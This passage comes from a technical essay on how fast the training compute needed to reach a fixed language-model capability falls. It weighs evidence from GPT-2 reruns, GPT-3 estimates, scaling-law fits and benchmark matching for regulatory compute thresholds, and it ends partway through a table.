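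On this evidence, agents had improved the speedrun by a few per cent as of mid-2026, and nanochat by 11% in Karpathy's first attempt. These tasks suit agents well because an experiment takes minutes and produces a single score. Testing a change to a model near 10^25 FLOP can cost millions of dollars, so the same agents would get far fewer attempts.

### How much carries over to larger models

A run of 4×10^19 FLOP is 250,000 times smaller than one at the European threshold. Some evidence suggests that its lessons still apply at the larger scale. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon, which began as a speedrun record in 2024. Gundlach also finds that the speedrun's improvements help a model of 1.5 billion parameters almost as much as one of 124 million.

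Other evidence suggests that part of the gain is specific to small models. If the speedrun's 30-fold gain had carried over in full and better text had added another factor of three, nanochat would have needed about 90 times fewer operations than GPT-2, but in January 2026 it needed about 22 times fewer. The targets differ, and GPT-2's compute is uncertain enough to explain much of the gap, but Karpathy also reports that some speedrun techniques did not work in nanochat. One setting he had tuned on smaller models was wrong for larger ones, and he advises checking every change at the size that matters.

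Gundlach compared the speedrun with the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The speedrun's rate implies a gain of 6.8× from 2019 to 2023, while the experiments imply 2.9×. He suspects that some speedrun techniques do not scale, that contestants have tuned too closely to the benchmark, and that the experiments missed some real improvements. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 further agent runs, does not claim that methods from the optimizer track would scale.

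nanochat's rules guard against some of this. One setting, the number of layers, determines the model's width, training length and learning rates, and a change has to work at every depth before Karpathy accepts it. The speedrun has no such rule, and its contestants can tune each setting to one small model and one loss. For this reason nanochat's slower fall is probably the better guide to what a developer could use elsewhere, though both contests miss any gains that grow with scale.

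### Help from later models

Karpathy trains nanochat from scratch in the usual sense that the parameters start at random values and no teacher model supplies answers during the main training. But for its training text, the January run used an existing dataset, FineWeb-Edu, which the AI company Hugging Face selected from FineWeb. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues present both collections in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

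The Decoder's *Research shows that high-quality education data is key to AI performance* describes how Hugging Face filtered FineWeb for educational value. The company used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate a sample of web pages, then trained a smaller classifier on those ratings. It used the classifier to score the rest of FineWeb and kept only pages with at least 3 points out of 5. Although people wrote most of the text, the selection depended on ratings from a model far stronger than GPT-2.

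Under a strict definition, then, the $73 run measures assisted reproduction cost. Llama-3-70B, which helped filter nanochat's training text, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That took roughly 6×10^24 FLOP, or 150,000 times the compute of nanochat's own training. The filtering itself used very little compute by comparison, and many other developers use the same text, so it would be unreasonable to attribute all of Llama-3-70B's training compute to nanochat. But no developer could have made FineWeb-Edu this way in 2019.

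Gundlach estimates that better text, with the amount of text held fixed, gives a gain of 2× to 4×. If all of that gain came from the model's ratings, operations would have fallen by 6× to 11× without them (about 1.3× to 1.4× a year) instead of 22×. The ratings probably had a smaller effect, because human raters or older classifiers could have picked out some of the same pages. Training nanochat on text chosen without a stronger model would be a cheap way to test this, but nobody seems to have done it.

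A second problem is that Nvidia used benchmark scores to choose the mixture of documents in ClimbMix, the text used for the March record. *Nemotron-CLIMB Data Curation* describes how the company grouped documents by subject, trained 112 small models on different blends, and learned which blends led to better scores. CORE is also a set of benchmarks, so some of the 27% saving may come from text that suits this kind of test. The saving might be smaller if the target were a broader measure of ability.

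ClimbMix may also contain text that a model wrote. Nvidia likely drew on Nemotron-CC, another large collection it has published, in which models rephrased some of the web pages. If so, the March run used some synthetic training data, and it depended on stronger models for some of its text as well as for the choice of pages.

The speedrun is closer to independent reproduction. All contestants use the same FineWeb text, so the speedrun's 31-fold gain includes no improvement in data. FineWeb's makers also did not use a chatbot's ratings to choose the pages. However, the pages come from web crawls that ran into 2024, when some of the web was already machine-written. The agents' contributions also come from much stronger models, although so far they make up only a few per cent of the gain.

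## GPT-3 priced without a training run

OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the shortcut C ≈ 6ND gives its training compute as:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15×10^23 FLOP

That is about 350 times the estimate for GPT-2, and far too much for volunteers to repeat every few weeks. Without reruns, an analyst can list the improvements made since 2020, estimate how much compute each one saves, and multiply the savings. By one such estimate, from January 2024, a model at GPT-3's level then needed about 170 times less compute than in 2020, or 3.6× less each year.

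### Open attempts to match GPT-3

The closest thing to a rerun was Meta's OPT-175B, a model with as many parameters as GPT-3, announced in May 2022. Meta gave researchers the model, the code and a logbook of the training. *OPT* (2022) describes the model as comparable to GPT-3 and puts the run's carbon emissions at 75 tons, against an estimated 500 for GPT-3. But emissions also depend on the chips and the electricity supply, so these figures don't give the ratio of compute. Any ordinary model with 175 billion parameters needs about 10^12 FLOP per training token, so Meta's run shows that a second developer could reach GPT-3's level by much the same route, but gives little idea of the least compute needed.

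Other open models of the period were smaller. The chip company Cerebras trained a family of models with up to 13 billion parameters, which *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) presents as the first open attempt to get the best result from each compute budget. Cerebras chose the amount of training text by a rule named after Chinchilla, a 2022 model. The rule comes from a scaling law, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives as:

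loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here 1.69 is the loss that no model can get below, and the other two terms shrink as parameters (N) and tokens (D) increase. For GPT-3 these terms are 0.06 and 0.25, so the model had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. According to the formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.0×10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute.

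Trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest Cerebras model used about 2×10^22 FLOP, a sixteenth of GPT-3's total. The formula predicts a loss of 2.10 for the Cerebras model and 2.00 for GPT-3. This suggests that the Cerebras model fell short of GPT-3, but the comparison is rough because the two models were trained on different text.

### The six factors

The January 2024 estimate is for the compute OpenAI would have needed then to train a model that scores about as well as GPT-3 on a broad set of tests and that users would prefer to GPT-3 about half the time. It multiplies together the gains from six improvements.

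| Improvement | Central value | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated transformer design and training settings | 2.5× | 1.25× to 6× | An experiment on small models, marked down |
| Mixture of experts | 2.5× | 1.25× to 5× | Several published experiments, marked down |
| Unpublished methods | 3.5× | 1.5× to 13× | Guesswork from indirect signs |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.0× | 1.5× to 4.5× | The Chinchilla scaling law |
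| Better training text | 2.2× | 1× to 6× | Results from small models, marked down |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5× | 1.7× to 3.3× | Published utilisation figures |

The analyst gave each range an 80% chance of containing the true value, or 90% for mixture of experts. The central values of the first five factors multiply to 144. The published figure of 170 is higher because it is the median of a simulation that drew a random value for each factor and multiplied the draws. Better use of the chips shortens training but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it counts only towards the hardware total, which has a median of 414.

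Dividing GPT-3's compute by 170 gives 1.9×10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 dates from about four years before the estimate, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 3.6 a year, halving every six and a half months. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days. About 1,264 H100s have the same total rated speed and, with 414 times less work for the hardware, would finish in just over 50 minutes. At Heim and Koessler's price, the computing bill would fall from about $220,000 to $1,300.

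The saving from balancing parameters and text is the best supported. The analyst took this factor of three from the AI company MosaicML, which calculated that a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 610 billion tokens, would slightly outperform GPT-3 using 1.1×10^23 FLOP. The formula above gives nearly the same saving with a different split between parameters and text.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao had measured a sixfold compute saving for the updated transformer, but only on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The analyst cut this to 2.5× because such gains often shrink in larger models. Published experiments showed savings of 4× to 7× from mixture of experts, and the analyst reduced those too, partly because Meta had found that the benefit declined with scale. Both discounts are reasonable, but their size is a matter of judgement.

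The factor for unpublished methods is the largest and has the weakest support. The analyst inferred it from Google's Gemini Ultra, which seemed to have used four to five times GPT-4's compute without doing better on language tasks, and from OpenAI's 2.5-fold price cut with GPT-4 Turbo. But Google spent some of that compute on images and video, and the price cut may reflect cheaper inference, not cheaper training. Without this factor, the total falls from 170× to 49×, or 2.6× a year, and the compute needed rises to 6.5×10^21 FLOP.

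The analyst estimated the cost of reproducing GPT-3 independently, without help from any model as good as GPT-3. This restriction mattered most for the training text. Microsoft had trained a small model, phi-1.5-web-only, on web pages picked for their educational value, and it beat a similar model trained on about 3.5 times as much text. But Microsoft used GPT-4 to label 100,000 samples for the program that picked the pages. The analyst still allowed the method, reasoning that people could label the samples for about €25,000. That is nearly 20 times the computing cost of the whole hypothetical run, and a figure for training compute would not include it.

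Combining the ranges for the first five factors gives a saving of roughly 30× to 1,000× (80% interval), or 2.3× to 5.6× a year. This assumes the errors are independent. If the analyst was too generous about every factor, or too cautious, the true value could easily lie outside the interval.

### Why separate gains may not multiply

Multiplying the factors assumes that each improvement saves the same proportion of compute whatever else the developer has changed. But two improvements may correct the same weakness, in which case the second saves less than it would alone. The analyst knew this and tried to estimate each factor as if the previous improvements were already in place. Few experiments measure gains this way, so the adjustment was mostly guesswork.

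*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes an experiment that bears on the first factor. Gundlach and his colleagues took a modern transformer and reversed four changes made since 2017, in its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. These are mostly the changes the analyst counted as the updated transformer. Measurements of each change alone implied a combined saving of 3.55×. The measured combined saving was 1.33×, or 2.7× on another reading of the training curves. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original. An old component can do badly in a new design because the other parts no longer suit it, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it was.

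Gains from data and from model design may also overlap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han found separate gains of 12.0× from newer text and 3.7× from newer recipes, which multiply to 44×. But when they compared the 2019 recipe and text directly with those of 2025, the gain was only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. They still consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in their test scores. The direct comparison is more relevant for estimating compute.

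With the 1.33× figure, the combined gain in each study was roughly a third of the product of the individual gains. The same shortfall would reduce the GPT-3 estimate from 170× to about 60×, or 2.8× a year. That reduction may be too large, because the analyst had already lowered several factors and both studies used models far smaller than GPT-3.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, puts all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, at probably less than 10×. The January 2024 estimate for the same kind of improvement is 22× (2.5 × 2.5 × 3.5) in half the time. The essay relies heavily on Gundlach's experiments, so it adds little independent evidence, and its author had no experience of training language models. But most of the disagreement is about the unpublished methods,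 which outsiders can't check.

### A later model with the same compute

A different check uses an existing model, gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI released in 2025. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that it used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. He derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from the difference.

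The claim of equal compute holds up reasonably well. OpenAI gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b, or about 210,000. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, training gpt-oss-20b would have taken 3.0×10^23 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, it could have taken twice that. gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, so the lower total implies about 14 trillion tokens of training text, roughly 46 times as much as GPT-3 was trained on.

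A higher score at equal compute does not yet show how much compute a developer could save at an equal score. To convert one into the other, Ho used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models that did not use step-by-step reasoning. Suppose those models would have needed compute C1 to reach gpt-oss-20b's score, and gpt-oss-20b used C0. Then:

gain = C1 / C0

rate per year = gain^(1 / years between the models)

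GPT-4 used an estimated 68 times as much compute as GPT-3. Matching GPT-4's score with GPT-3's compute would therefore be a 68× gain in compute efficiency, or 2.3× a year over five years. If newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every capability level, a developer could also match GPT-3 with 1/68 of its compute. If they save more in large runs than in small ones, the saving at GPT-3's level would be smaller.

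The upper end of Ho's range is harder to support. At 5× a year for five years, the gain is about 3,100×, so the older models would have needed some 10^27 FLOP to match gpt-oss-20b. That is far more compute than GPT-4 used, and near the top of the test a large increase in compute may add only a few points. Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 did more than trivially well are now saturated, and gives a score of 93% on MMLU for OpenAI's o3. There is also an error in the other direction, because GPT-4 benefited from better methods than GPT-3 did. Models restricted to 2020 methods would have needed more compute than the comparison assumes.

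gpt-oss-20b can also reason at length before it answers, which GPT-3 was not trained to do. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), training a model to reason can replace roughly a tenfold increase in its main training compute. If that applied in full here, Ho's range would drop to between 1.3× and 3.2× a year, and the rest of the gain would come from reasoning, which uses more inference compute. The correction is probably smaller, because the tenfold figure comes mainly from mathematics and science problems, where reasoning helps more than it does with factual knowledge.

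gpt-oss-20b's training compute also may not reflect the compute needed to reach its capability without help from stronger models, because OpenAI may have trained it partly on their outputs. Ho's range contains the January 2024 estimate of 3.6× a year, but the two agree less than this suggests, because that estimate excluded both reasoning and help from stronger models. Both the range and the estimate are well above the 1.6× a year from the GPT-2 reruns.

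A training run could test the bottom-up estimate. Excluding the unpublished methods, the estimate is that a developer could match GPT-3 with 6.5×10^21 FLOP. That would cost about $4,500 at Heim and Koessler's price or $12,000 at nanochat's cost per operation, which a university or regulator could afford. In early 2024 the analyst knew of no such attempt and did not expect a leading company to publish one, since nobody was buying GPT-3-level models optimised for cheap training.

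## A scaling law fitted to language models from 2012 to 2023

An analyst can also measure the fall in compute by fitting a formula to published results, without training a model or listing individual improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to language models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. That is a fall of 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×, and several later forecasts of AI progress rely on it.

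### Adding the date to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula, with letters in place of its fitted numbers:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on a test text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can get below. A and B set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those terms shrink as N and D grow.

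This formula contains no date, so it predicts the same loss for a 2013 model and a 2023 model of the same size. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow each year:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y0))

Y is the model's publication date, Y0 is a fixed starting year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates estimated from the data. If g_D is 0.7, a training set does as much good as one twice its size did a year earlier. A developer who waits a year can therefore shrink N by a factor of e^(g_N) and D by a factor of e^(g_D) and still reach the same loss. Since compute is about 6ND, it falls by the product of the two factors, and the halving time in years is:

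h = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

A halving time of eight months means that g_N and g_D add up to 1.04.

To estimate these rates, Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models with results on three standard tests, two made of Wikipedia articles and one of newspaper text. Most results came from about 200 papers, and they tested 25 models themselves. Only 231 models had a known loss, date, size and amount of training text. The researchers kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

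They then compared around 90 variants of the formula, leaving out one result at a time and checking how well the others predicted it. The preferred variant gives each test its own A and B but assumes the same rate of progress for all three. It drops E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. Its predictions explain about 91% of the variation in the results left out.

The fit gives little evidence about where the gains came from. The preferred variant attributes almost all of them to better use of data and almost none to better use of parameters. But Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse this split, while the total gain stays fairly stable. The split doesn't matter for a compute threshold, which depends only on the total gain.

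### Why the intervals differ

The central estimate has changed little between versions, but the interval around it has changed a lot.

| Estimate | Halving time | Interval | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, March 2024 | 8 months | 5 to 14 months (95%) | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Conference version, preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Conference version, many formulas pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (95%) | 3.0× (1.4× to 130×) |
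| Anson Ho's 2026 list of estimates | 7.6 months | 2 to 20.5 months (95%) | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |

The first version's interval, which Epoch AI also gives in its summary of the work, seems to come from a single formula. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes what look like the unrounded figures, 8.4 months with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version's main interval comes from pooling estimates from many formulas, so it also covers uncertainty about which formula is right.

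The range of 1.5× to 64× a year looks wider still, which Ho attributes to updated data. He adds that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code, which made little difference. But the conference version's abstract already rounds the pooled interval to halving times of 2 to 22 months, which convert to 64× and 1.5× a year. The 2026 figures therefore appear to be the conference interval in other units, so they give a regulator no new reason to think progress may be much faster.

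The interval is wide partly because newer models in these data also tend to be larger, as with image classifiers. When Ho and colleagues tried to fit only the non-transformer models, the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse.

Over two years, a rate of 1.5× a year would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 4.4×10^24, and a rate of 64× a year would lower it to 2.4×10^21. The 64× rate is hard to believe, because it implies that a developer could have matched GPT-3 three years later with 1.2×10^18 FLOP, less than five times the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012. Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of the fastest rates and say they report them for transparency. The 1.5× rate is easier to accept because it is close to the 1.6× a year from the GPT-2 reruns.

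### What the formula assumes

The formula uses only a model's date, size and amount of training text, so it assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this biases the estimate if a developer's choice of compute depends on how good its methods are.

If developers with better methods also attract more money and train larger models, the fit overestimates the effect of compute, because some of the improvement came from their methods. The estimated rate of progress is then too low, since it is the effect of a later date divided by the effect of more compute. If developers with weaker methods compensate by using more compute, the estimate is too high.

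Ho concedes that the assumption is false and that the bias could go either way. He thinks progress might be as much as nine times slower than the original estimate. If "nine times slower" refers to the exponential growth rate, the halving time rises from 7.5 months to more than five and a half years, which is progress of 1.13× a year.

Developers can differ widely in how much compute they need to reach the same score. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, which may explain much of the gap. A scaling law fitted to these three families alone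 would imply that methods got worse between 2021 and 2023.

Ho and colleagues also measured only pre-training, the main pass over text. Their estimate omits gains from post-training, so it understates how fast the required compute falls for a regulator who defines the reference model's capability by what users can do with it. The fit may miss much of the progress in data too, because text chosen to improve reasoning or knowledge can raise benchmark scores more than it lowers loss on a fixed text. But most of the models date from before developers could train on the outputs of strong chatbots, so the estimate is fairly close to the compute needed to reproduce a capability independently.

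A third assumption is that better methods save the same proportion of compute in runs of every size. The formula implies this because the factor that turns N into N_eff depends only on the date. If newer methods save 90% of the compute in a run of 10^25 FLOP, then under the formula they also save 90% in a run of 10^18 FLOP.

The trend fitted by Ho and colleagues implies a total saving of 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but they found no saving of even 10,000× in their data. They warn against concluding that very small models could match much larger ones through modern methods alone. They also tried formulas in which α and β change over time, so that newer designs could benefit more from scale. These fitted about as well as their preferred formula, so published results alone were not enough to tell whether savings depend on size.

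### Old and new designs side by side

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues tested the third assumption by training their own models with old and new designs. They mainly compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context window.

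The paper compared transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters against LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million, all trained on the same collection of web text. Both designs received equal effort in tuning the learning rate. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer at about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3×10^16 FLOP. The paper's revised ratios, 7.9× and 29×, also rise with compute.

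Reversing four later improvements to the transformer left loss falling with extra compute at almost the same rate, so together those improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The choice between two standard optimizers made a similarly constant difference.

If a transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, its advantage has no fixed value and keeps growing. Gundlach and his colleagues fitted a curve to each design and extended both to 2×10^23 FLOP, their estimate of the frontier in 2025. There the total gain over an LSTM is 21,400×:

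21,400 ≈ 846 (LSTM to transformer) × 10 (parameters and text) × 2.5 (everything else)

The second factor comes from correcting the Kaplan rule, OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. That rule increased parameters faster than text as compute grew, while the Chinchilla rule increases both in proportion.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI notes that the transformer runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10^17. A run of 10^23 FLOP is about 100,000 times larger than the largest transformer run and more than a million times larger than the largest LSTM run.

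Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the measured ratios. A power law through 6.3× and 26× reaches about 14,000× at 10^23 FLOP, excluding any gain from mixture of experts. If the revised ratios apply at the same two amounts of compute, the extrapolation gives about 9,000×. The trend could also change at larger sizes, and nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near 10^23 FLOP to check.

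Another weakness is that the LSTMs may be less well tuned than the transformers, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on how to scale LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Other adjustments might narrow the gap with transformers further, especially in large models. But the experiments may also understate the transformer's advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and transformers tend to gain more from longer ones.

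The factor of ten for parameters and text comes from a calculation that assumes developers followed the Kaplan rule closely. GPT-3 used slightly more than 2×10^23 FLOP, but the Chinchilla formula gives a saving of only about threefold for it. Developers may have made a smaller mistake than the calculation assumes.

Other evidence supports the general pattern more than the exact numbers. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests by a University of Chicago team on a 165-million-parameter model. Three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5×, while the team estimated from earlier research that the transformer gives a gain of 10× to 50× in large models. But the team tested only one model size, so it did not measure how the gains change with scale. Also, one of the three improvements, FlashAttention, saves time rather than operations.

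Ho and colleagues had also estimated the transformer's contribution, by giving it a separate term in their formula. The gain they found hardly grew with scale, from 8.4× at 10^22 FLOP to 9.6× at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 725× at 1.3×10^22 FLOP. Their baseline is a fixed LSTM, whereas Ho and colleagues compare designs of the same date, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of almost a hundredfold. The two studies largely disagree about what happened after 2017. In Ho and colleagues' account, researchers kept finding improvements at a steady rate, while in Gundlach and colleagues' account, developers mostly got more out of the transformer by training larger models.

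The totals also disagree by more than they first appear to, because they cover different periods. Gundlach and his colleagues account for a gain of 6,930× over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. They compare this with the earlier 22,000×, which is about three times as large but covers only the nine years from 2014. At a halving time of 7.5 months, the gain over eleven years would be almost 200,000×, nearly 30 times what they can explain.

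### Why the size of the reference model matters

If savings grow with scale, the halving time depends on the reference model's training compute. In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the gain over a 2012 LSTM is 6.3×, or 12.6× with the factor of two that Gundlach and his colleagues allow for mixture of experts. Over eleven years, a 12.6× gain averages 1.26× a year, which halves the compute needed every three years. At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the gain is 6,930×, or 2.2× a year, which halves the compute needed every ten months.

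Extended to larger models, the power law through the two measured ratios implies a gain over an LSTM of roughly 1,900× at GPT-2's training compute and 130,000× at GPT-4's, or 2.0× and 2.9× a year from 2012 to 2023. The exact values depend on the extrapolation, but a regulator who measured the fall in required compute on models of GPT-2's size would have set too low a rate for GPT-4. Erdil and Besiroglu had found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the required compute halved faster at higher accuracy targets.

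These figures are averages over a period that included the one-time switch to transformers. GPT-4 is already a transformer, so the switch cannot reduce the compute needed to reproduce it after 2023. The Chinchilla correction dates from 2022 and has probably also produced most of the reduction it can. A rate that includes both changes is therefore a poor guide to how fast a threshold tied to GPT-4 should fall.

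*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, because mixture of experts halves the compute needed at every scale. The 63% growth comes from the larger training runs, and the compute needed to match any one model in the series does not fall.

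Tadepalli isolates the part of the gain that does not depend on scale, which is about 2.6× over eleven years, or 1.09× a year. The Ho estimate he uses is 2.7× a year, and he gives the two rates equal weight. After two years, the first rate would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 8.4×10^24, and the second to 1.4×10^24. The lower rate leaves out better training text and everything invented after early 2023, so it is probably too low for a regulator to use. But it shows how much of the measured progress comes from two changes that developers have already made.

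Future inventions could favour large models again. If they do, the compute needed to reproduce GPT-4 will fall faster than small experiments suggest, and such inventions may be hard to recognise before someone tries them in a large run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which capability depends on the quality of algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

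capability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. The compute needed for a fixed capability K is K/A until A reaches the square root of K. After that, it stays at the square root of K however much the algorithms improve, and a threshold that kept falling at a constant rate would cover weaker and weaker models. According to the appendix, Gundlach and his colleagues have shown conclusively that a formula without scale dependence is wrong. "Conclusively" is too strong for models near 10^25 FLOP, given how far the researchers had to extrapolate.

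Observations of larger models have not yet settled whether progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measures progress with a capability index, had too few starting models of different sizes to test this.

### What the 3× figures contain

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes argues that several well-known estimates of about 3× a year agree only by coincidence. He compares the eight-month halving time with two other figures. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4× a year. A paper by Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about 3× a year after allowing for cheaper hardware.

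Byrnes thinks the first figure mostly reflects scale dependence. Suppose a transformer needs a tenth of an LSTM's compute in runs of 2018 size and a hundredth in runs of 2025 size. If developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only build larger ones, the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold in seven years, or 1.4× a year, without any new ideas. He believes Ho and colleagues' method would count that growth as algorithmic progress.

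One commenter doubted that scale dependence would make the estimate misleading. The data include models of many sizes from the years after 2018, so if later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. That is true in principle, but model size and date rise together in the data, and formulas with changing exponents fitted almost as well. Ho now accepts that scale dependence makes his estimate misleading, though he does not want to rely too heavily on one set of small experiments.

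Byrnes attributes much of Amodei's figure to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might count this as a 1.5× gain in efficiency, but an outsider would see only more chips working at the usual utilisation. Someone who multiplied the company's efficiency gain by its growth in computing power would count the same work twice.

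Byrnes also finds 4× a year too large, since it compounds to about 16,000× over seven years. A commenter pointed out that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate and said his team had estimated 1.68× in 2020. Byrnes changed his wording but still doubts that progress has sped up so much.

The third figure concerns inference compute, and Byrnes attributes it mainly to distillation. A regulator can't use it to lower a training threshold. Another commenter objected that distillation should give a single gain when developers first adopt it, not a yearly one. Byrnes answered that teacher models keep improving, so a student model of fixed size does too.

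Byrnes divides progress into five kinds. The last column of the table adds each kind's effect on the training compute needed for a fixed capability.

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate | Effect on reproduction cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction | Probably under 10× since 2018 | Lowers it |
| Methods that allow longer inputs | Important, but no figure | Lowers it if the reference capability needs long inputs |
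| Fitting the program to the hardware | Large at first, then limited by a ceiling | None in FLOP, though training takes less time and money |
| Better data, including distillation | Important, but no overall figure | Lowers it; gains from distillation lower only the assisted cost |
| Post-training, reasoning, and use of images and tools | Not measurable as efficiency | Lowers it if the reference capability depends on them |

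He checks his account against nanochat, which cost 600 times less to train than GPT-2:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (fitting the hardware) × 8 (better data)

Only the learning algorithm and the data reduce the number of operations, so this split implies a 40-fold fall in operations, or 1.7× a year. That is reasonably close to the 22-fold fall, or 1.6× a year, from the operation counts. But Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so the agreement shows only that his account is possible.

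The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who said Gundlach's team had tested only a handful of changes, while researchers had produced more than 40. He listed methods from recent Chinese models, including the optimizer Muon, which he thought was worth about 2× alone. A member of Gundlach's team replied that they had set out to explain progress only up to early 2023 and had left out later methods on purpose. In response, Byrnes raised his estimate for the learning algorithm from 3–5× to 10×.

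The same commenter pointed out that large training runs have achieved between 30% and 55% of their chips' rated speed since 2019, with little sign of a trend. That supports leaving hardware tuning out of an estimate in FLOP. Others objected that small experiments could easily miss improvements that matter only in large models, and Byrnes has no good answer except to admit that the accounting is probably inexact. He also notes that the experiments account for nearly all of the trend Ho and colleagues found, even though they omit several advances that should have contributed to it.

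A gain of 10× since 2018 is only about 1.3× a year, far below Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year for all software progress. Ho, who made that guess, acknowledges that it would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, in late 2024, even though the two designs look broadly similar. He suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain. Better data would also help explain why models improved in the year before he wrote, when training compute hardly grew and the transformer could therefore benefit little from extra scale.

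## GPT-4 matched by later, smaller models

The scaling-law fit ends in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, and covers only pre-training. Developers have since released dozens of models that score as well as GPT-4 on standard tests, many of them trained with much less compute. Benchmark matching uses these models to measure how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to match a given capability fell by 16× to 60× a year, based on models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The 60× at the top of Barnett's range appears to come from this estimate.

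### A line through the cheapest models

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, after correcting a few entries, and test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. At the time, the company's Intelligence Index was a plain average of ten benchmarks. He kept only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI labels "Confident" or "Likely", which left 80 models with an index score of at least 5.

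For each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, he listed the models that reached it in order of release and dropped any that used more compute than an earlier one. He then fitted a straight line to the rest:

log10(compute) = a − s × years

The compute needed for that score falls by a factor of 10^s each year, so a slope of 1 means a tenfold fall.

| Index score | Period covered | Models on the line | Fall per year | Scher's weight |
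|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or above | March 2023 to August 2025 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 or above | March 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
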